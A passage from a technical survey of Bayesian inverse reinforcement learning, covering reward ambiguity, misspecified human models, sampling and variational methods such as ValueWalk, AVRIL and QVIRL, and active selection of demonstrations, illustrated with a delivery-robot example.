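| Maximum causal entropy behaviour | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
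| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only the reward for steps that can never happen | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | At least the scale, and in some environments much more | Not always, if outcomes are random |

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. An owner who never errs and prefers the 14-minute route reveals only that w is above 4. If the owner instead chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5 and picks that route 62% of the time, w must be 5, because the rate of mistakes shows how close the two options are. But this extra information comes from the assumed form of the noise. If people's mistakes follow some other pattern, the robot will infer precise values that their choices don't support.

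### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward consistent with the human's behaviour leads to the same decision. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that this is usually the case when the robot works in the environment where it learned and its model of the human is correct. Under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, these rewards all rank policies in the same order. Under the optimality model, they agree on the best policies but usually not on how the rest are ranked. That is enough for a planner that always finds a best policy, but a planner that may fail to find one also needs to know how the other policies rank.

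The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the street at the end of the short cut becomes crowded nine times in ten, the reward that penalises crowds gives the short cut an average of −9, while the reward that favours them gives it −1, even though both fitted the owner's past behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, wherever the new environment has different outcome probabilities, the remaining rewards include some that give each action any chosen average score.

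A change in the discount factor can be just as damaging. Suppose someone shapes a reward using γ₁ and a planner then uses it with γ₂. A little algebra gives

R + γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [R + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)] + γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The last two terms are potential shaping for γ₂, so they don't affect behaviour. The term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) does, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh R however close the two discount factors are. In the example above, a planner with γ = 0.5 would still choose the park under the original reward (−8.5, against −9 for the market), but would choose the market under the shaped reward (−7, against −12.5 for the park).

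Skalse and Abate measure how bad this can get using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. If the outcome probabilities change at all, or if the discount factor changes in an environment where actions make a difference, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour are at distance 1 from each other. This result concerns the worst reward in the set, which a typical algorithm might not choose, and it assumes that the reward can be any table of numbers.

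Most designers consider a much smaller set of rewards. The delivery robot can consider only rewards made of minutes and close passes, which rules out any shaped table with a bonus for visiting the market. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), notes that such restrictions can make the negative results disappear. If only a single kind of step ever earns a reward, for example, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the designers have then removed the ambiguity themselves, by deciding what the owner could want. An auditor who finds a narrow posterior over w should check how much of the narrowing came from the owner's walks and how much from the list of candidates.

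### What different situations add

Cao and colleagues describe the ambiguity in a way that also suggests a remedy. They consider a person who maximises reward plus a randomness bonus of weight λ, and suppose that the observer knows this person's policy π exactly. Choose any function v that assigns a value to each state. Then exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values:

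f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

where T gives the probability of each next state and the sum runs over next states. A count of the unknowns shows why. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The action probabilities in each state have to add up to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and the other 100 are free. They are the values v. Behaviour shows what the person prefers overall, but not how much of that preference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

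To separate these, the observer needs to see behaviour driven by the same reward under different conditions. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant if they have different discount factors, or come from environments in which the same actions have sufficiently different effects. In the market and park example, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same predictions at γ = 0.9. A less patient person, with γ = 0.5, would prefer the park under the original reward and the market under the shaped one, so an observer could tell the two rewards apart by watching that person.

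Known deadlines can help in a similar way. As the end of a task approaches, less future reward remains, so choices increasingly reflect the immediate reward. For tasks of fixed length, Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour from a single environment determines the reward up to a constant. The observer must know the reward for the final state, the reward rule must not change during the task, and the person's possible actions must lead to enough different patterns of state visits.

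These results rest on assumptions that are hard to meet in practice. They assume that the observer knows the policies exactly, whereas a robot has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations that separate immediate from future reward are almost redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward. The person's reward must also be the same in both environments. An owner who is careful around pedestrians near a school and careless on an industrial estate may have two different trade-offs, and a method that assumes only one will average them or get them wrong.

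### Goals and irrationality

Varied environments help only if the observer already knows how people turn rewards into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer without that knowledge. They write a person's policy as p(R), where R is the reward and p is the planner, the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases. The observer sees the policy but not R or p.

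Without assumptions about how a person plans, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's owner always takes the slow route. They may care about pedestrians and plan well. They may instead enjoy close passes but plan so badly that they always pick the route they like least, or they may want nothing and walk that way from habit. The second explanation fits the Boltzmann formula as well as the first, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by a difference in scores, and reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. The delivery robot rules out the second explanation because its designers assumed that β is positive.

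Watching the owner in more environments does not help, because reversed goals combined with reversed planning predict the same behaviour as the ordinary explanation in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that, whatever policy an agent follows, some reward compatible with everything it has seen would make its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

There is a two-step argument that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do, fails to rule out the strange ones. The standard formal version of this preference measures an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and halves its prior probability for each additional bit.

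Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair that explains the behaviour can be much shorter than the policy itself. A few odd pairs are hardly longer than the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations available. One has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward.

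Second, any sensible pair (p, R) has a mirror image with both signs reversed, and adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer. If it took ten bits, the sensible pair would start out favoured 1,024 to 1 over its mirror image. No observation could change those odds, since the two make the same predictions. The number of bits depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

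Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the odd ones. If it needed 1,000 more bits, a simplicity prior would favour the odd ones by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. They reason that a sensible planner has to include the details of human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about which choices are rational. The argument is plausible, but the mirror image is a problem even if the argument fails, because the proof for the mirror image assumes only a reasonable programming language.

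### What further assumptions buy and cost

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. When a chess player loses, spectators conclude that the player made a mistake, not that the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot establish them, and propose building a few into the machine.

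Every Bayesian method in this field already relies on assumptions, such as the rule that better actions are more likely and the list of candidate rewards. Richer versions add findings from psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that when the robot had the correct model of a person's irrationality, irrational behaviour sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier.

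One drawback is that somebody has to supply the model of human behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Another drawback is that designers who disagree about the assumptions cannot settle the dispute by observing behaviour. If an owner keeps arriving late, one designer may see poor planning and another a relaxed attitude to time. Their robots would learn different rewards from the same data, and more observations might never show which designer was right.

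When the design is explicit, a town council can look up what the robot assumes about people, for instance that owners plan ten minutes ahead, and ask a psychologist whether that is reasonable. Bayes' rule computes the posterior as if these assumptions were true, so the posterior doesn't show whether they are reasonable.

### Which errors in the human model are tolerable

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters how wrong one can be before the learnt reward becomes misleading. Skalse and Abate answer this question for unlimited data, using two standards. The stricter standard requires the learnt reward to rank all policies as the true reward does, while the looser one requires only that both rewards have the same best policies.

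The model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard. The Boltzmann model meets the stricter standard if the only error is in β, even if the person's true β depends on what they want. It meets the looser standard for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best actions most often. That would include many imperfect people, but not someone systematically biased towards a worse option. The maximum causal entropy model meets the stricter standard only if the error is in the weight on randomness.

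A wrong β is harmless in this theory because rescaling the learnt reward compensates for it, and rescaling does not change how the reward ranks policies. The delivery robot's reward cannot be rescaled, because its designers fixed the weight on minutes at 1. For the owner's single walk, changing β from 0.5 to 0.1 only flattens the posterior, from 0.101, 0.345 and 0.554 to 0.239, 0.295 and 0.467.

With more data, the same error can make a robot nearly certain of the wrong weight. Suppose the owner's true weight is 20 and their true β is 0.1, so that they take the slow route 83% of the time. Over 25 days, this might mean 21 slow trips and 4 quick ones. A robot that assumes β = 0.1 puts 99.6% of its probability on w = 20. If β were 0.5, an owner with w = 20 would take the quick route only about once in 3,000 trips, so four quick trips would be almost impossible. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 therefore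 becomes practically certain from the same 25 trips that w is 5, and gives the true value a probability of about 1 in 77 million.

Treating β as unknown, as Bobu and colleagues did, would not be enough to identify w if the owner always faced the same two routes, because w = 20 with β = 0.1 and w = 5 with β = 1.6 both predict that the owner avoids the close pass 83% of the time. The robot would need to see other choices. If avoiding a close pass took ten minutes instead of four, an owner with w = 20 and β = 0.1 would still do it 73% of the time, while one with w = 5 and β = 1.6 would almost never do it.

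Errors about the discount factor or about how the world responds to actions are more serious. If the robot has either wrong, none of the three standard models meets even the looser standard, and Skalse and Abate expect the same of most possible models. Even a small error can leave the learnt reward far from the true one. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Over 100 steps, a factor of 0.99 reduces a delayed reward to 37% of its value, while 0.98 reduces it to 13%. If a person is indifferent between 10 points now and a reward in 100 steps, a robot that assumes 0.98 instead of 0.99 will infer that the later reward is worth 75 points instead of 27.

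Chan and colleagues simulate the same mistake. A person in a grid world can reach a reward at the bottom or another at the top, but looks at most four steps ahead and so sees only the bottom one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality watches the person go down and concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. Across random environments and a driving simulation, irrationality harmed the inference far more when the robot wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew about the irrationality.

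### How bad a small error usually is

Worst-case theorems may make the problem look more hopeless than it is. Hong and colleagues address this by measuring the gap between the assumed and the real human with the KL divergence, which compares two sets of action probabilities. They show that if actions are continuous, such as steering angles, then for any data set there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the error in the inferred reward, measured as a squared distance between parameters, is more than half the maximum. However, the construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the robot happened to observe and almost nowhere else.

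For better-behaved humans, they prove an upper limit:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an observed action curves as θ changes, and the result requires c to be above zero for both the model and the real person. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding never causes someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward in tests on grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, which used both simulated biases and a bias taken from real human data.

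The experiments are encouraging, but the formula's guarantee can be weak. For weights between 1 and 20 and β = 0.5, the delivery robot's formula gives a c of about 0.00008, because an owner who cares a lot about pedestrians behaves almost identically whether w is 19 or 20. A KL divergence of only 0.01 would then allow an error in w of about 15 minutes per close pass, which is most of the range. Skalse and Abate also object that the theorem assumes a single best-fitting reward, which is rarely available, and that two rewards can have similar parameters but lead to very different behaviour.

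They prove that for any human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can make the inferred reward badly wrong. But they point out that the proof relies on people whose preferences are so weak that they act almost at random whatever their goals are. Excluding very weak preferences would be a natural way to avoid these cases. Small errors in action probabilities therefore seem less worrying in practice than a mistaken belief about what the person is trying to do or is able to do.

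### Teaching, and options the person did not have

Because the human in an assistance game has a reason to teach, a robot may assume that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Such a robot might interpret the owner's 14-minute walk differently, inferring that w is lower because someone with w = 20 would have taken a 20-minute detour to show it more clearly. That inference has no basis if the owner was simply delivering a parcel.

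Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared mistaking a teacher for someone simply doing the task with the reverse mistake. They proved that in any game where human and robot share a payoff, the literal interpretation, which assumes the human is simply doing the task, is more robust to being wrong. Their experiments with human data supported this result and showed that assuming the human is teaching is sensitive to error. A robot that does not know whether its owner is teaching it should therefore interpret the owner's behaviour literally, even though it may learn more slowly from a good teacher.

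Robots can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This error affects the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over all the options the robot assumes the person considered.

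Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated grids, each with lava and a goal. They varied which options a simulated human had and which options the robot assumed the human had, and ran 24 trials for each kind of mismatch. They measured regret relative to a robot that had the correct set of the human's options, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

| The robot's assumed options | Is the best option really open to the human? | Mean regret |
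|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some imaginary | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some imaginary | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the typical mistake did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row comes from a few very bad errors, the worst with a regret of 24.7. In these cases, the human had only bad options and chose the least bad, but by chance every alternative the robot imagined was better than the human's choice. The human therefore seemed to have chosen the worst option available, and the robot inferred the opposite of the truth, that the human wanted to spend as much time as possible in as much lava as possible.

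The first two rows mirror each other exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel out on average if the human would make the same choice from either set. However, robots that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, while robots that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err on the side of too many.

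Most of these option sets were random, but one experiment used a more realistic bias. The simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The best path avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the human did not consider it and demonstrated a long path through lava instead. The robot assumed that the human had considered and rejected the better path. Its posterior was too wide, and it was wrong enough to produce a regret of 0.666.

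### Certain and wrong

A single closed road can lead the delivery robot to make the same mistake. Suppose its owner does not much mind close passes, and the true w is 1. Roadworks close the quick route, and the owner takes the slow one ten days in a row. The robot's model does not include the roadworks, so it assumes that the owner could have taken either route and treats each trip as another choice in favour of pedestrians. With β = 0.5, its posterior after ten days is 99.1% for w = 20, 0.9% for w = 5 and about 4 in 100 million for w = 1. The ten trips contain no information about w, so a robot whose model included the roadworks would still assign a probability of one third to each value.

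The calculation is correct, and none of the usual warning signs appears. An assumed β of 0.1 would still give w = 20 a probability of 98.9%. If the robot estimated β as Bobu and colleagues suggest, it would infer a high β, because w = 20 fits all ten trips perfectly. Someone who reads the file sees a narrow distribution based on consistent evidence. If the robot then makes a 12-minute detour to avoid one close pass, the posterior implies a 99.1% chance that the owner is no worse off. Each such detour actually leaves the owner worse off by 11 points, equivalent to 11 minutes.

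A narrow posterior is therefore evidence about the owner only to the extent that the model is right. It shows that the data distinguish clearly between the candidates, given the model's assumptions about the available options, β and what the owner might care about. The same holds for a narrow posterior that an auditor computes over a trained network's objective.

Designers can reduce the problem by putting their doubts into the model. If they had allowed a 10% chance that the quick route was closed during those ten days, the posterior would be 82.7% for w = 20, 9.0% for w = 5 and 8.3% for w = 1. Seeing more slow trips would never raise the robot's confidence in w = 20 much above 83%.

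The difference becomes much larger once the road reopens and the owner takes the quick route on the eleventh day. The robot whose model includes closures now assigns 67% probability to the true value, w = 1, and 0.3% to w = 20. The other robot treats all eleven trips, ten slow and one quick, as free choices. It assigns 91% to w = 5 and about 1 in 109,000 to the true value.

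## Computing the posterior

The delivery robot's posterior took one line of arithmetic per candidate because there were only three candidates and two routes whose scores were easy to add up. In a larger problem, where each of 64 street corners had an unknown reward with three possible values, there would be about 3 × 10³⁰ reward functions to check. The value of an action would also depend on everything the person might do afterwards.

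The second difficulty usually adds more computation than the first. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on the Q-values Q(s, a; θ), which assume optimal behaviour after the first action. An algorithm therefore has to work out optimal behaviour under each candidate reward, which means solving a complete planning problem from scratch each time.

### One planning problem per candidate

The original sampler of Ramachandran and Amir, called PolicyWalk, copes with the number of candidates but still has to plan for each one it considers. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method, which means that it wanders through the space of reward functions and spends time near each one in proportion to its posterior probability. One step goes as follows:

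1. Propose a reward function close to the current one.
2. Solve the planning problem for the proposal to obtain its Q-values.
3. Use the Q-values to compute the likelihood of the person's behaviour, and multiply it by the prior.
4. Move to the proposal if this product is higher than the current one. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay.

Suppose a sampler for the delivery robot is at w = 5, where prior times likelihood is 0.207. It always accepts a move to w = 20, where the product is higher, at 0.333, but accepts a move to w = 1 only 29% of the time, because 0.061 / 0.207 = 0.29. In the long run, it spends 10.1%, 34.5% and 55.4% of its steps at w = 1, 5 and 20, and these are the posterior probabilities. The sampler doesn't have to compute the denominator of Bayes' rule, because it cancels in the ratio.

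Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior the chain approaches the correct distribution in polynomial time. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this bound grows with the square of the number of states, so it soon stops being useful, and that it does not cover infinite state spaces.

In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation sampling takes on square grids. Successive samples from a chain resemble each other, so they counted effective samples, the number of independent samples that would give the same information. They compared PolicyWalk with a version that uses gradients to make better proposals, and with their own method, ValueWalk.

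| Seconds per effective sample | Grid of 9 squares | Grid of 36 squares | Grid of 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid, while ValueWalk would take about 13 minutes. The gap widens when planning requires training a neural network. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian IRL takes more than ten hours on a graphics processor to generate a single sample for Atari games.

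### Comparisons instead of planning

Brown and colleagues avoid planning by changing the evidence. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from comparisons between demonstrations, and its likelihood asks only which of two recordings should score higher:

P(j preferred to i | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·Φⱼ − w·Φᵢ)))

Φᵢ is the list of 64 learned feature totals for demonstration i. Because the network that produces the features stays frozen, the method can compute these totals once and store them. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs, so testing a new weight vector takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications to score the demonstrations, plus 66 comparisons. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian IRL, at ten hours per sample, would take over a century to produce the same number.

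Agents trained on the average reward from this posterior beat the best demonstration in all five Atari games tested. In Breakout, they averaged 391, while the best demonstration scored 32. Training on the average reward also sometimes worked much better than training on the single most probable reward. In the racing game Enduro, agents scored 488 with the average reward and 135 with the most probable one.

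The speed depends on having comparisons, and in these experiments the comparisons followed the true game scores, so they contained no human mistakes. In small grid worlds with more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings, standard Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX, which generated its own comparisons by ranking random behaviour below the demonstrations. Bayesian REX did better when the demonstrations were imperfect but ranked. Its posterior covers only the weights in the last layer, so the reported uncertainty leaves out any doubt about whether the network learned the right features.

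### Working backwards from action values

ValueWalk keeps the ordinary likelihood, based on the person's actions, but reverses the calculation. Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning. Going from Q-values to rewards takes one line, the inverse Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

T again gives the probabilities of the next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each one. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting that discounted value leaves the reward.

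The market and park routes show how little computation this takes. With γ = 0.9, going to the market has a Q-value of −13, and continuing from there to the customer has a Q-value of −10, so the reward for the first step must be −13 − 0.9 × (−10) = −4. The same calculation for the park gives −10.5 − 0.9 × (−5) = −6. Both match the original rewards, and recovering them didn't require searching for the best route.

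At each step, ValueWalk proposes a set of Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, checks the rewards against the prior and the Q-values against the person's actions, and accepts or rejects both together. The prior needs a correction factor because a small region of Q-values corresponds to a region of rewards of a different size. Every part of the calculation is differentiable, so the sampler can use the posterior's gradient to propose distant points that are still plausible.

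On a 3×3 grid, the posteriors from ValueWalk and PolicyWalk did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards. They also showed an ambiguity that a single estimate would have hidden. The expert always headed for the final square, whose true reward was 10, but the data were also consistent with a mildly negative reward there if the other squares were negative too, since the expert might have been trying to end the task quickly.

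ValueWalk can handle continuous states, but training becomes slow. On three standard control tasks, including a simulated moon landing, training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for the fastest competing Bayesian method. Choosing an action after training took less than a millisecond. In these tasks ValueWalk also estimates the average over next states from the single next state recorded in the data, so it is no longer an exact reference.

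### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

AVRIL, Chan and van der Schaar's method, is a faster alternative to sampling. It uses variational inference, in which the designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and an optimiser adjusts the mean and width until the curve is as close as possible to the posterior.

AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. The other outputs Q-values and predicts the expert's actions. For each observed step, training tries to increase

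log P(a | s; Q) − KL(q(R) ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

where q is the fitted reward distribution. The first term rewards correct predictions of the expert's actions, and the second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third links the two networks, by requiring the reward implied by the Q-values to be likely under q. There is no planning loop at all.

The weak point is the second network, which holds one value for each action instead of a distribution. One set of Q-values implies one reward function, so the third term pulls an entire distribution towards a single point. Chan and van der Schaar call this step "theoretically suspect". They tested AVRIL on intensive-care records, where it matched doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics at least as well as competing methods. The learned reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell, which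 makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so they could not use the records to check whether the stated uncertainty was right. They compared AVRIL with a known reward only on a toy grid, where it was correctly less certain about squares the expert had not visited.

In later tests, λ largely determined the posterior that AVRIL reported. On a 3×3 grid, Bajgar and colleagues used a prior with a standard deviation of 66 for each reward, and the exact posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At 0.2, it reported standard deviations below 0.2 for five of the nine squares, and at 0.5, it reported standard deviations below 0.001 for eight of them. Someone who saw only the output at λ = 0.5 would think the demonstrations had determined the reward almost completely.

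### A distribution over action values

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues introduced Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), which combines the speed of curve fitting with ValueWalk's approach of working from Q-values back to rewards. QVIRL fits a joint bell curve over the Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it.

For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. Two Q-values are strongly correlated if their embeddings are similar. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the person's choice probabilities unchanged. Behaviour is therefore much better evidence of the differences between a state's Q-values than of their overall level, and the uncertainty about that level is shared by all the Q-values in the state.

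They also determine how uncertain the reward is. If a step has a single possible next state, the variance of its reward is

Var(R) = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V) + γ² Var(V)

where V is the value of the next state. Suppose Q and V both have a standard deviation of 10, and γ = 0.9. If they were independent, the reward would have a standard deviation of 13.5. With a correlation of 0.95 it has one of 3.2. A method that ignored the correlation would report four times too much uncertainty.

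Two approximations keep the calculation fast. V is the maximum of several Q-values that each follow a bell curve, but V itself does not follow one. QVIRL therefore uses Clark's 1961 method, which takes two Q-values at a time and replaces their maximum with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. The likelihood also has to average over the uncertain Q-values, which QVIRL approximates with a formula that moves predictions towards even odds as uncertainty grows. With two actions, β = 2 and a difference of 1 between the mean Q-values, the better action gets a probability of 0.88 if the difference is certain and 0.70 if it has a standard deviation of 2.

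Training then balances fit to the expert's actions against distance between the derived reward distribution and the prior. On small grids, Bayes' rule determines this balance. In continuous environments, QVIRL needs an adjustable weight, also called λ, so it too has a setting that can affect how much uncertainty it reports.

### How accurate QVIRL's posterior is

The main test used 100 random 8×8 grids. Each square's reward was drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and one move in ten was random. A simulated expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each. All the methods were given the rules for how moves worked. QVIRL used the expert's true β, and its prior was the distribution that generated the rewards. The reference posterior consisted of 5,000 samples from ValueWalk.

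| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% intervals that contain the true reward | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| 90% intervals that contain the expert's true action probability | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted action probabilities (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

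QVIRL's intervals are almost perfectly calibrated, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. AVRIL did worse even though it had an advantage, as Bajgar and colleagues chose its λ by comparing its output with the reference posterior on ten separate grids.

The 90.1% coverage is weak evidence for the method, however. The true rewards were drawn from the prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have covered the truth 90% of the time. Its log density would have been about −2.52, only slightly worse than the reference's −2.43, because 25 observed steps provide little information about 64 separate rewards. The distances from ValueWalk are a harder test, and the results are more mixed. QVIRL's reward posterior is much closer to the reference than AVRIL's, but its predicted action probabilities are only a little closer.

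The next test measured how well an agent performs when it plans with each posterior. One version of the agent maximised the average return, and a cautious version maximised CVaR, the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the posterior. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward. The last two columns score the agents under ValueWalk's posterior, and these scores can exceed 100 because some rewards in that posterior give higher returns than the true reward.

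| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return over the posterior | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, cautious | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best under the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

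QVIRL comes close to the slow sampler on average return, but its cautious policy gives up 16.8 points of average return and improves the worst cases by only 0.7, a gain well within the statistical noise. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the extremes of the posterior less faithfully than the middle. Its bell curves are symmetric, whereas several exact posteriors in their 3×3 example were skewed towards low rewards. An auditor interested in rare, large losses should therefore not assume that good coverage at 90% extends to the tails.

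The last row shows why a cautious agent might reject the truly best policy. That policy crosses squares the expert never visited, where the posterior still allows very low rewards, so it does badly in the worst cases.

### Larger environments

QVIRL also worked in two continuous environments, Lunar Lander and a motorway simulation called Highway. It reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its performance varied less between runs. The other methods matched it with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and 3 in Highway. QVIRL predicted unseen expert actions well after a single demonstration, while the others overfitted at first.

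The largest test used two Atari games, with raw pixels as input and 20 demonstrations per game. IQ-Learn, the strongest comparison method, learns a single set of Q-values without a posterior. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions.

| Method | Pong, score | Space Invaders, score | Pong, log-likelihood of unseen actions | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | 597 | −14.81 | −18.67 |
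| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | 740 | −12.43 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | 658 | −8.79 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | 701 | −2.09 | −5.19 |

In both games, the difference between QVIRL and IQ-Learn is within the reported error, so adding a posterior did not noticeably harm play. QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to learn from raw pixels.

The scores do not show that the posterior is right. No exact sampler can run on Atari, and the tests did not compare reward intervals with the true reward. The log-likelihoods are the closest available check. QVIRL has the best ones, partly because its predictions average over uncertainty while the other methods' predictions do not. But both games have six actions, so uniform guessing gives a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the reported figures are averages per action, as their size suggests, QVIRL's predictions were worse than uniform guessing even in Pong.

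The prior is also much harder to examine than in the grids. On Atari, it combines four measures of how similar two screens are, with weights the researchers set by hand for each game. In Lunar Lander and Highway, training adjusts the prior's scale along with the posterior, so there is no fixed prior that someone could dispute before training.

All the demonstrators in these experiments were programs that followed the Boltzmann formula, and QVIRL used their true β. Bajgar and colleagues separately tested QVIRL with the wrong β on grids. With little data, predictions were best when QVIRL assumed an expert somewhat less reliable than the real one, and overestimating reliability was generally worse than underestimating it. That test measured how well QVIRL predicted actions, but didn't check whether the reward intervals still contained the true reward. Calibration against a known reward therefore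 remains untested for human demonstrators, for wrong human models and for anything as large as Atari.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

An accurate posterior can also reduce human effort by showing which demonstrations would be most informative. Suppose the delivery robot needs to determine whether w is 5 or 20. If avoiding a close pass takes four extra minutes, an owner with w = 5 takes the slow route 62% of the time and one with w = 20 almost always does, so the robot may not learn much from the choice. If it takes twelve extra minutes, the probabilities are 3% and 98%, so the robot should ask to see that choice instead.

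A standard measure of a question's value is expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues used it on grids to choose the starting squares for up to 30 short demonstrations. Choosing with QVIRL's posterior led to nearly the same performance as choosing with ValueWalk's. With AVRIL's, performance stopped improving after about ten demonstrations, as one might expect when a posterior narrows too soon. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL performed substantially better when starting states were selected this way from 100 candidates than when they were random.

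Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply the idea to comparisons and to rewards represented by neural networks. Their networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each. A full table of correlations among just the 4,096 connections between those layers would have nearly 17 million entries.

Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network briefly on eight answered comparisons and records how its parameters move. From these movements it extracts 200 directions, and it then tracks a bell curve over positions along those directions only, which needs a table of 40,000 entries. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a tool from navigation and robotics, updates the curve:

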